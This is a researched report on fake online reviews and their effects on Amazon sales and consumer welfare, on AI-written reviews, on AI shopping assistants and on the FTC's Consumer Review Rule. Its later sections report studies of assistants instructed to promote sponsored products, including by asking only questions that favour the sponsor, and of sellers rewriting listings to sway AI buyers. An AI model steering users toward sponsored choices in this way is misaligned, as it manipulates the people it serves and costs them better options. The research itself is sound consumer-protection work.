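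After the campaign started, the rank number rose by about 22% among the unlucky products and fell by about 16% among the others. If two products both started at number 10,000, the unlucky one would slip to about 12,200 and the other would climb to about 8,400, which is 31% lower. That 31% difference is the researchers' estimate of the fake reviews' effect. Sellers in both groups presumably refunded reviewers for buying the product, so those purchases shouldn't explain the gap.

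Prices and advertising changed by similar amounts in the two groups. The researchers repeated the test with invented purge dates and found no effect, as expected if the method was sound. Still, 48 products is a small comparison group, and the margin of error runs from about 14% to 45%. The purge also coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic, when people suddenly wanted different products. The method adjusts for changes that affected all products in a given week, but a surge in demand for particular kinds of product could still distort the result.

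The estimate is in ranks, not units sold, so it is strong evidence that buying reviews raises sales, and weaker evidence about how much.

### Advertising or deception

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless, or even useful. A good new product can get stuck without reviews because few people buy a product that has none. If the seller pays for the first few reviews, people will try the product, like it, and leave honest reviews that keep sales going. On this view, fake reviews work like advertising, which is worth paying for only if customers will like the product.

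Chrysanthos Dellarocas made a version of this argument in 2006. In his model, sellers of better products buy more fake reviews than sellers of worse ones if the same increase in rating attracts more additional customers when the rating is already higher. For example, if going from 4.5 to 4.6 stars attracts more buyers than going from 3.5 to 3.6, the seller of the better product gains more from the same boost.

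The more obvious theory is that sellers of poor products use fake reviews to deceive people. To test the two theories, He and colleagues looked at what happened after sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Good products should have kept their sales and ratings, while bad ones should have disappointed their buyers.

Sales fell soon after the last Facebook post. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average rating in new reviews dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, while the share of one-star reviews among them rose by about 70%.

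Part of that 70% rise in the share of one-star reviews happens simply because the fake reviews stop. Suppose a product gets 12 reviews a week during a campaign, of which five are fake and one is an honest one-star review. One-star reviews are then 8% of the total. When the fake reviews stop, the same one-star review is one of seven, or 14%. The share has risen by about 70% with no change in customers' opinions. The researchers say that the number of one-star reviews also rose, but so had the number of customers.

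Comparing with the weeks before the campaign avoids most of this problem. New reviews averaged 4.3 stars in those weeks and 4.1 two months after the campaign ended, so ratings did end up lower than they started.

New products provide the best test of the advertising theory because they need a first few reviews. Their sales rose more than those of other products, but their later ratings fell further. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new reviews two months after the campaign gave one star.

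The researchers also trained software to tell one-star reviews written after a campaign from those written before it. The later reviews more often contained words such as "broke", "return" and "waste money". The software was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the difference in wording is modest.

A buyer's disappointment doesn't prove that a product is terrible. Someone who expected a 4.5-star kettle may give one star to a kettle that deserves three. Sherry He and colleagues argue that this buyer has still lost out, by either paying too much or passing over a better kettle.

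The evidence therefore favours deception as the main explanation, at least for the market in fake Amazon reviews. Paying for reviews can work differently when the payment doesn't depend on whether the review is positive. In a 2020 study of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, Li, Tadelis and Zhou found that mainly high-quality sellers chose to offer rewards for reviews, and that this made the market work better.

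### Honest sellers and suspicious shoppers

Fake reviews can also hurt sellers who never buy them. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) distinguishes misinformation, in which shoppers believe a false rating and buy the wrong product, from mistrust, in which shoppers know some ratings are false and therefore doubt all of them.

Mistrust of reviews can hurt honest sellers. For example, a kettle's genuine reviews might suggest that 90% of buyers are happy with it. A shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews, in which case only 60% of buyers are happy. The shopper therefore expects 78% of buyers to be happy (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90). This makes the kettle's advantage over a mediocre one look smaller than it is, and its maker may have to cut the price.

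Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people real Amazon product pages and asked how likely it was that the seller had bought reviews, paying more for more accurate answers. On average, participants put the chance at 42% for products whose sellers had bought reviews and 39% for products whose sellers apparently hadn't. In a smaller follow-up survey where participants could also read the reviews, the averages were 35.2% and 34.8%. Participants knew that fake reviews were common but could barely tell which products had them.

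The researchers also estimated what ratings would look like without the fake reviews. They treated reviews as fake if they came from people who had given five stars to several products that bought reviews. By this method, about 47% of the five-star reviews on these products were fake, and removing them lowered the products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. After that correction, about 41% of buyers were satisfied with these products, compared with 64% for honest products. This supports the deception theory, but it is not an independent check, because Hollenbeck worked on both studies and they follow the same products.

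Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of how people shop on Amazon and simulated the market with and without fake reviews. The table compares three situations with a market where there are no fake reviews and buyers don't suspect any. The percentages come from the totals in the 2024 draft, which account for sellers adjusting their prices.

| | Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | No fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | Fake reviews, suspicious shoppers |
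|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold by sellers who buy reviews | +28% | −3% | +25% |
| Units sold by honest sellers | −2.6% | −1.5% | −4.1% |
| Benefit to shoppers | −0.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

The right-hand column is closest to the real Amazon. Products with fake reviews sell a quarter more, and the median one costs 23 cents more. The median honest product costs 6 cents less because its seller has to compete on price. Shoppers who stick with honest products save a little, but those who buy the wrong product lose more. The average loss per shopper is small, and the draft gives it as 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another.

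Suspicion of reviews alone hardly hurts shoppers in this model, and may even help them a little, because highly rated sellers can't charge as much extra when ratings are less believable. But the model assumes a fixed set of products, so it leaves out good products that never reach the market because nobody would believe their reviews.

The two versions of the study differ on whether fake reviews benefit Amazon. The 2024 draft states that fake reviews raise Amazon's revenue slightly, but its totals show a fall of about 1%. In the later version, *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform".

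Even if that is right, Amazon may have little reason to act. The last two columns show that revenue falls further if Amazon removes fake reviews without persuading anybody that it has done so, because sellers of bad products lose sales and shoppers are as suspicious as before. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, the most profitable approach would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking just enough reviews to be believed. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, Osborne reports, but has made no finding against the company.

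The simulation treats Amazon's revenue as a share of sales over a fairly short period. People who have a bad experience with a seller are less likely to use the same site again, so a company that cares about keeping customers has more reason to remove fake reviews than the table suggests.

### An experiment with one bad product

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested whether fake reviews make people choose worse products. They asked 10,000 adults in the United Kingdom to shop on a website that looked like Amazon. Each person chose one of five products of the same type (headphones, dash cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), all at the same price. Some participants, picked at random, received the product they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully.

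Which?, a British consumer group, funded the experiment and had already tested the products in laboratory-style trials. In each category, it had rated one product a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy", and three in between. Participants didn't see these ratings. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups and showed the groups different information about the Don't Buy product.

| What the group saw | Chose the Don't Buy | Chose the Best Buy |
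|---|---|---|
| Genuine ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and obviously suspicious reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated rating, fake reviews and a badge from the site | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Someone choosing at random would pick the Don't Buy product 20% of the time. Genuine reviews cut that roughly in half, but fake reviews raised it above 20%, so shoppers who saw them did worse than if they had chosen at random.

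The site listed products by star rating, so inflating the Don't Buy product's rating also moved it up the page. Some of the effect of the stars may therefore come from position on the page, which changed what people looked at in the Expedia experiment.

The suspicious reviews worked nearly as well as the more convincing ones, even though some were for face cream and in others the reviewer admitted that the seller had paid them. One reason may be that people didn't read them, since those who saw the suspicious reviews were less likely to say they had read the reviews.

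To put a price on these mistakes, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products, including the Which? scores, and asked how much they would pay. The survey rewarded honest answers. On average, people would pay £132 for the best vacuum cleaner and £36 for the worst. Based on these values, participants who saw genuine reviews chose products worth about £59 on average, while those who saw inflated stars and fake reviews chose products worth about £52, a loss of 12%.

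That is far more than the loss of under 1% in the simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. The experiment measures the loss to people choosing among five products when one is bad and has fake reviews. The simulation spreads the loss over a market where honest sellers make most of the sales and people can also buy nothing.

The loss was smaller for people who said they distrusted Amazon reviews. Frequent Amazon users were fooled more than occasional users and spent about 30 seconds less on the task.

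The warning banner told people that some reviews were fake and gave tips for recognising them. It recovered about 44% of the lost value. But most of the people it steered away from the worst product chose a mediocre one instead, and the share who chose the Best Buy didn't rise.

*Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a British government study by Alma Economics, found smaller effects. About 4,900 people chose between three similar products. Well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to choose a product, or 9.2% if it cost more than £80. Badly written ones made them 5.3% less likely to choose it.

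Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Alma Economics added fake review text to products that were otherwise alike and had similar star ratings. Akesson and colleagues also inflated the rating and replaced genuine reviews that would have warned people about a bad product. A clumsy fake review may put buyers off when it appears among genuine praise, but still help sell a product when it replaces complaints.

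Alma Economics also tested a notice saying that the site had taken steps to moderate misleading content, and it made no difference. That notice reassured people, while the banner in the other experiment told them to be careful and how to do it.

Alma Economics estimates that fake review text costs British consumers between £50 million and £312 million a year, or roughly £1 to £6 per adult. The figure leaves out inflated star ratings and reviews of services such as restaurants, so the true cost is probably higher. But the study's participants weren't spending their own money, and people may choose more carefully when they are, so the estimate could also be too high.

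### Who may post a review

Some websites let anyone post a review, while others accept reviews only from customers. Researchers can use this difference to find manipulation without seeing anyone pay for it.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. If a hotel's owner posts fake praise, it should show up on TripAdvisor but not on Expedia, while guests' real opinions should be similar on both sites after allowing for differences in who uses them. The researchers expected independent hotels whose owners had only one hotel to gain more from fake reviews, and the reviews were consistent with that.

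Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, which doesn't require proof that a reviewer ate there. They used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings, or had more close competitors. The result depends on Yelp's filter being roughly accurate. If the software filters out more reviews of small independent restaurants for some other reason, it would produce the same pattern.

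The method that worked for hotels wouldn't work on Amazon, as He and colleagues point out, because fake reviewers there actually buy the product. About 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted from the products in their study had the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96% of the reviews it kept, so the label doesn't help to tell them apart.

As with cinema tickets on Rotten Tomatoes, requiring reviewers to buy the product makes it expensive to attack a rival with bad reviews, and the rival gets part of the money. Customers who are put off may also go to a third seller instead of the attacker. Gandhi and colleagues found that buying bad reviews for competitors was much less profitable than buying good reviews for one's own product.

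### How many reviews are fake

Estimates of how common fake reviews are vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classified about 42% as "fake or unreliable". Alma Economics estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews were fake in three product categories on the shopping sites it studied. "Unreliable" can include honest reviews that software flags as suspicious, so the 42% figure would be higher even if both methods worked perfectly.

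Other figures give the share of products with fake reviews instead of the share of reviews that are fake. In the data collected by Gandhi and colleagues, sellers had bought reviews for 19% of products. The researchers built the sample around products they had seen in the Facebook groups, so the 19% doesn't apply to Amazon as a whole.

Nobody outside the trade knows for certain which reviews are fake, so researchers rely on software. Hollenbeck told Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that it's "quite difficult to tell", because the writers have a strong financial incentive to sound authentic. Alma Economics trained its software on reviews of the products that He and colleagues had followed, then used it on 2.1 million reviews from nine shopping sites. The best clue was whether products shared reviewers, since a fairly small pool of people writes most of the fakes. The software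 could still miss fakes that sellers had bought in some other way.

As with Deezer's detection of AI-generated songs, small error rates have a large effect on estimates of how many reviews are fake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 10% of the 900 honest ones. It flags 170 reviews, or 17%, and more than half of those are honest. If it flagged only 2% of the honest reviews, the total would be 98, very close to the actual 100.

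Shopping sites have better data than outsiders, including payment details and reviews blocked before publication. Amazon says it spent more than $500 million in 2019 and employed over 8,000 people to reduce fraud and abuse, but this work covers much more than reviews. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that regulators and other outsiders usually can't get the data needed to audit a company's claims about fake reviews.

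Counts of removed reviews are also hard to interpret. If a site blocks 20 million fake reviews one year and 30 million the next, its software may have improved, or sellers may have tried harder to cheat. Shoppers would need to know how many fake reviews got through, but the company can't count the ones it failed to detect.

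## Reviews written by AI and AI assistants that choose products

Until recently, people had to write fake reviews themselves, but a language model (software such as ChatGPT that generates text) can now write hundreds in a few minutes. Shoppers have also begun using language models to read reviews and pick products for them.

### Whether anyone can tell

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues tested whether people and AI models could tell AI-written reviews from real ones. They first studied 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products to see how customers write. The reviews averaged 30 words, and more than half contained a misspelling. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write reviews in a similar style, including occasional mistakes.

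The test set contained 25 of the Amazon reviews and 25 written by o1. The AI-written reviews were longer on average (66 words against 36), but statistical tests found no significant difference in length, tone or number of mistakes. With only 25 reviews of each kind, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

In the first study, 288 British adults imagined that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department and labelled each review real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labelled 65.8% of the real reviews real, but also 64.2% of the AI-written ones. Their average confidence was 67%, but people who were more confident, took longer or used AI tools regularly were no more accurate than others. Younger people did slightly better.

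The second study gave the same 50 reviews to seven AI models, three times each.

| Judge | Real reviews labelled real | AI-written reviews labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

No model was right more than half the time. The o1 model wrote all the fake reviews but recognised them in only one of 75 attempts.

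In the third study, people judging whether reviews were real went largely by the star rating and tended to take glowing reviews for fakes. The correlation between a review's rating and how often people judged it correctly was −0.72 for real reviews and +0.75 for AI-written ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models relied more on length and tended to treat long reviews as real.

People's suspicion of praise does little to protect them from fake complaints. A fake complaint is expensive to post on Amazon, where an attacker has to buy the rival's product. It costs much less on a site where anyone can post, and readers are more likely to believe it than fake praise.

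These results cover one category of product and models from early 2025. Newer models may be better at judging reviews, but also at writing them. The seven models had no special training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specially trained software detected AI-written reviews well, and others in which detection failed without information about which model had written the text.

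An AI-written review isn't always fake, since a customer might ask ChatGPT to tidy up an honest complaint. Some of the 25 "real" reviews may have been fake in the sense used here, because some Amazon sellers pay people to write reviews. Even software that recognised AI writing perfectly would therefore miss some fake reviews and flag some honest ones.

### Clues outside the text

AI companies can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text their models write, but current watermarks don't work on text as short as a review. Meng and colleagues recommend checking who the reviewer is and whether they bought the product. Proof of purchase isn't enough by itself, as we know from the refund schemes on Amazon, but a false review can still conflict with other records.

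*Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a statement by Singapore's competition and consumer regulator, CCCS, describes a customer who discovered that someone else had posted a review under her name on a car website. The regulator then confirmed with seven other customers that reviews under their names were also fake. The owner of the car-detailing business admitted posting fake five-star reviews for two years.

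A beauty chain checked a batch of negative reviews against its own records. Mothership (2026), a Singapore news site, reports that the chain can usually match a review to an appointment, a payment or treatment notes, but couldn't match these. Someone was also sending the company screenshots of the reviews and offering to have them removed. A salon can make this kind of check because it knows its customers, but it wouldn't work for a kettle sold through dozens of shops. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's account of the result.

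On 30 September 2026, the Singapore regulator announced its largest fake-review case so far by number of businesses. The company Reputifly ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, that had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses since at least 2023, according to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026). Clients bought packages of reviews that appeared at intervals on sites including Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot.

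The service used AI to write reviews with deliberate imperfections, and people recruited on the messaging app Telegram posted them for a fee (AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) gives the fullest account). Clients could follow their ratings on a dashboard, and the service replaced reviews that the websites took down.

The provider admitted its part, promised to stop and offered to donate the proceeds to charity. Of the 47 businesses in the first phase of the investigation, 45 admitted buying reviews. They agreed to remove the reviews and to display a public apology for six months. The regulator is still investigating the other two, which refused its terms.

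Although it used AI, Reputifly still paid people to post the reviews, presumably because websites are more suspicious of new or automated accounts. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026), an investigation published the day before the announcement, found suppliers selling fake reviews for S$5 each, or roughly US$4. Their clients included a law firm and a funeral home. By comparison, a fake review cost the seller $19.37 in the earlier example of a $25 product on Amazon.

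Hiring people to post reviews also leaves evidence. Suppose 100 clients each buy 30 reviews and 300 people post them, so that each person reviews ten businesses on the client list. If a city has 10,000 businesses and an ordinary customer reviews ten of them, only about one customer in ten would have reviewed any of the clients. Better writing doesn't hide that overlap, which was also the best clue for the software that Alma Economics built. The people posting could disguise it by reviewing many other businesses, but they would want to be paid for the extra time.

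Only the companies that run the websites can see all of this activity. Someone reading reviews of a funeral home sees a few plausible paragraphs and can't check whether the writers were ever customers.

### How an assistant gets from a request to a purchase

Suppose someone asks an AI shopping assistant for a cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat, costing under £150. The assistant's language model turns the request into search terms and a price limit, then searches one or more shops. Some assistants open the shop's website and read the page as a person would. Others use a feed that lists each product's details in a set order. The assistant compares the products, perhaps opens a few product pages, and suggests one or several. Some assistants can then put the chosen product in the cart and pay for it.

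A single bought review can help a product at several of these steps. Good reviews raise a product's rank in the shop, so they affect which products the assistant finds first. The listing shows the average rating, the number of reviews and sometimes a badge from the shop, such as Amazon's "Overall Pick". The assistant may also read or summarise what reviewers wrote.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) divides shopping by an AI assistant into five successive steps: recommending a product, shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, going to the checkout and buying it. A person who likes a product hasn't necessarily agreed to pay for it. In one test, the instructions tell the assistant that the user wants the purchase completed without interruptions unless they are truly necessary. As a safeguard, the researchers use a second, cheaper model that reads only the shopper's stated concern and the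 product information. Unless these justify buying, the assistant has to stop and ask the person to confirm.

### What changes an assistant's choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation online shop to find out what influences the products AI assistants choose. Each page showed eight real Amazon products from a single category, in two rows of four. The eight categories included toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. A model received an image of the page and instructions to buy something suitable for a typical person.

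For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, assigned badges at random, and made small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, any consistent effect on the model's choices came from them, not from product quality.

The table shows what happens to a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for badges and ratings are the researchers' own, and the others are calculated from their estimates in the same way.

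| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated products with more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. But with every model, raising a product's rating by 0.1 stars increased its chance of being chosen more than a 10% price cut did. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 stars could charge 67% more without becoming less likely to be chosen.

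That makes bought reviews more valuable. A product with 40 reviews averaging 4.4 stars needs eight fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5. They would cost about $155 at $19.37 each, and would raise the product's chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The page in this experiment contained nothing that would have helped a model recognise a bought rating.

Human buyers seem to react much less. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that raising a book's Amazon rating from 4.4 to 4.5 stars would increase its sales by a little over 1%. The comparison is rough, because readers often have other reasons to want a particular book, while the models were choosing among similar staplers for no particular buyer.

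The effect of position is harder to defend. People start at the top of a page to reduce searching, as on Expedia, but the models received the whole page at once, so choosing from the top row did not reduce their searching. The models also favoured different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the image with a plain list of product data, so it didn't come from the way the models read pictures.

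The models sometimes missed an obviously better choice. When the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different one about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. The models made fewer mistakes when the gaps in price or rating were larger.

The "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen in every case, but advertisers usually pay for a better position as well. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row and gaining the label would raise a product's chance from 10% to about 25%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chance would reach only about 11%. Some assistants may make the adverts that shops sell nearly worthless, while the shops' own badges become more powerful.

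A model update can also suddenly shift sales between products. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and products gained or lost large shares of sales although nothing in the shop had changed.

All three of these models are now out of date. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, measured bias differently, as how much more a product could cost before an assistant stopped favouring it. It found that across 14,976 trials, in which the researchers varied the order of the products, the assistant chose the one listed first 56.3% of the time. This rose to about 65% when other information gave little reason to prefer either product.

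For models whose choices depended on price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price of a pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, two small models whose choices depended little on price.

Those first figures are far below the estimates by Allouah and colleagues, in which moving to the top row had about the same effect as halving the price for two of the three models. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. When two pairs of headphones are identical, a model that takes price into account has a clear reason to choose the cheaper pair. When the choice is among eight different lamps, which is usually closer to a real search, several may be reasonable, so position can have more influence.

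*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which the shop controls ranking and badges, the sellers control their listings, and an AI assistant buys. The shop and the sellers could both benefit from exploiting the assistant's biases without agreeing to do so. The simulation assumes that a product's position affects the assistant's choice about eight to ten times as much as quality and price do, so it can't show how strong this bias is in newer models.

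### Sellers and sponsors who influence assistants

Sellers can also influence assistants without false reviews. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model one product's listing and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the assistant without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so these are large gains for a change of wording. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

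Only one seller in each market rewrote its description. If all eight did, much of the advantage might disappear, although sellers would then have to keep rewriting to avoid falling behind. Shoppers gain nothing when a stapler sells more because its description suits a particular AI model.

The company that runs the assistant may have a product to promote too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an eBook from a real catalogue using either an AI shopping assistant or an ordinary search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no better on average than the rest. Some of the assistants were instructed to persuade.

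*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which people chose sponsored books substantially more often when an AI assistant actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently. Afterwards, participants could keep the book or take $1. The persuaded participants were not significantly more likely to give up the book, so this measure doesn't show that persuasion left them worse off. The measure is weak, though, because someone can prefer a mediocre book to a dollar and still have missed a better book.

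*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines a less visible method, in which the assistant influences the result through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsor's vacuum cleaner has a long battery life but is heavy. An assistant that asks how long the battery should last, but never asks about weight, can honestly recommend the sponsor's vacuum based on the answers. The study used simulated shoppers, so it tests whether the method could work but can't show how often it would influence real people.

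### How many people buy this way

Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shopping sites from AI tools were 91% higher on Cyber Monday in 2026 than a year earlier. Adobe's two-year figure implies a rise of about 670% the year before, so growth has slowed sharply. These visits were made by people who clicked a link in an AI tool and then looked at the shop themselves.

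These visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. As with clicks on Amazon's recommendations, some of these visitors would have bought anyway. Someone who has already discussed vacuum cleaners with a chatbot is closer to buying than someone who followed a link on social media.

Purchases that the software completes itself are much rarer. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over those days, so the agents' orders were about one dollar in every 2,000.

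Purchases by AI agents are growing fast from that tiny base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which follows orders through the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops, counts 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. The average order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Forter sells services to shops preparing for AI agents, so it benefits if the growth looks impressive. Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was only three months old, and said people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

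### When the person approves one suggestion

Most shoppers who use AI today use it as an extra source of advice and can still compare products themselves. If the assistant presents one product and asks for approval, the shopper uses their own judgement mainly in making the request and saying yes or no.

The wording of a request affects which product an AI assistant chooses. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and put price first, price affected the models' choices much more and the shop's badge affected them less. A person who asks only for "a good office lamp" leaves those priorities to the model. Shoppers therefore need to work out more of their priorities before they see options that might change their minds.

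Accepting or rejecting an AI assistant's single suggestion is a weaker check than comparing several products. A vacuum cleaner with 4.5 stars and a fair price looks fine when the screen doesn't show a quieter one that costs £20 less. The shopper can ask for other options, but the same model would choose those too.

An AI assistant can read several hundred reviews, most of which a person would skip, and find the six that mention a battery failing after a month. A critic's reasons, which an average score discards, could again influence what people buy.

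The assistant still has to distinguish real reviews from fake ones, and the models that Meng and colleagues tested classified nearly all reviews as real. Better models may flag more reviews as fake, but the most useful clues are in purchase records and account histories. An assistant run by the shop could in principle use those records, while one run by another company has only the public page. The assistant with the best information about fake reviews may therefore belong to the company that earns money from the sales.

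When many people rely on one model, they also tend to get the same mistakes repeated, whereas shoppers judging a page for themselves make a variety of mistakes, some of which cancel out. A seller can also test listings against that model before shoppers use it. In the imitation shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, and some stapler brands were never chosen. If most people used one assistant, those brands could disappear even though some shoppers would have preferred them.

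It isn't clear how close an assistant's choices come to what its user would have picked. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had AI agents act as customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and compared them with real people doing the same tasks. An agent and a person chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This figure overstates the difference, because Amazon sells so many similar products that two people would rarely match either. Judging how well the agents did also requires the rate at which pairs of people agree.

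Another result from that study may matter more to people's spending. When the agents could choose not to buy anything, they still put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, whereas people often browse and decide to keep what they have.

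## Laws on fake reviews and recommender systems

A website that catches a seller buying reviews can delete the reviews or close the account, but it can't fine anyone, and it may earn money from the seller's sales. The United States and the United Kingdom now specifically ban fake reviews, with large fines for violations. The European Union also regulates recommender systems.

### What the US rule bans

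The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could already act against fake reviews under the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices in general. But it usually can't collect a fine for a first violation of that general ban. It can if the business broke a specific rule, so the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) gave it a stronger weapon. The Consumer Review Rule, as lawyers call it, took full effect on 21 October 2024. It bans six practices:

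1. writing, selling, buying or spreading reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described
2. paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
3. using reviews by managers, employees or their relatives that hide the connection
4. running a review website that poses as independent when the company controls it
5. suppressing negative reviews, in certain ways
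6. buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers generated by bots

The FTC also considered banning the use of one product's reviews to sell a different product. In its published *Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, the section proposed for that ban contains only the word "Reserved".

The second ban covers the typical deal in the Facebook groups, where a reviewer gets a refund only for a five-star review. The seller breaks the ban even if the reviewer loves the product. The ban doesn't cover rewards for an honest review whatever its rating, like those on Taobao that mainly high-quality sellers chose to offer.

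The Rule bans only two kinds of review suppression. A business may not use groundless legal threats or intimidation to get rid of a bad review, and it may not hide reviews for being negative while implying that the ones on display are all or most of those it received. A shop that hides its one-star reviews without implying this doesn't break the Rule, though it might still break the FTC Act.

### What a seller has to know

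A business that writes fake reviews itself can't claim it didn't know they were fake. If it bought them or got them from its staff, the FTC has to show that it "knew or should have known" they were fake, according to the agency's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). A manager who pays a marketing firm for 50 glowing reviews and never asks who wrote them could be liable. A business that only asks all its customers for reviews isn't liable, even if some of them lie.

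To collect a fine, the FTC must also show that the business knew the law banned what it was doing, or that the circumstances imply it knew. This gives the agency a reason to send warning letters, since a company that has received one can't easily claim it didn't know about the Rule.

The maximum fine, set in 2025, is $53,088 per violation. In April 2026 the FTC was still quoting that figure for breaches of its orders, which carry the same maximum. If a court counted every fake review as a violation, 20 of them could cost a seller more than $1 million. A fake review of the $25 product in the earlier example cost its seller $19.37, so a 1 in 2,700 chance of the maximum fine would double the expected cost. But most of the Amazon sellers that He and colleagues could trace were in China, where an American agency would struggle to collect fines.

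Customers can't sue under the Rule themselves, according to the FTC's questions and answers about it. The Rule's deterrent effect therefore depends on how many cases the agency brings.

### The first cases

By late December 2025, the FTC had accused only one business of breaking the Rule, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That business was Growth Cave, a scheme accused of making false claims about earnings. The review part of the case concerned testimonials by people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company.

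On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent ten warning letters and published a template, but didn't name the recipients. The template's example is a company that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, some of whom had never used its services. The template also mentions a "multi-office practice group", so at least one recipient may be a law firm or a medical practice. The law firm DLA Piper takes the letters as a sign that the agency plans to look for fake reviews, not just act when it finds them during other investigations.

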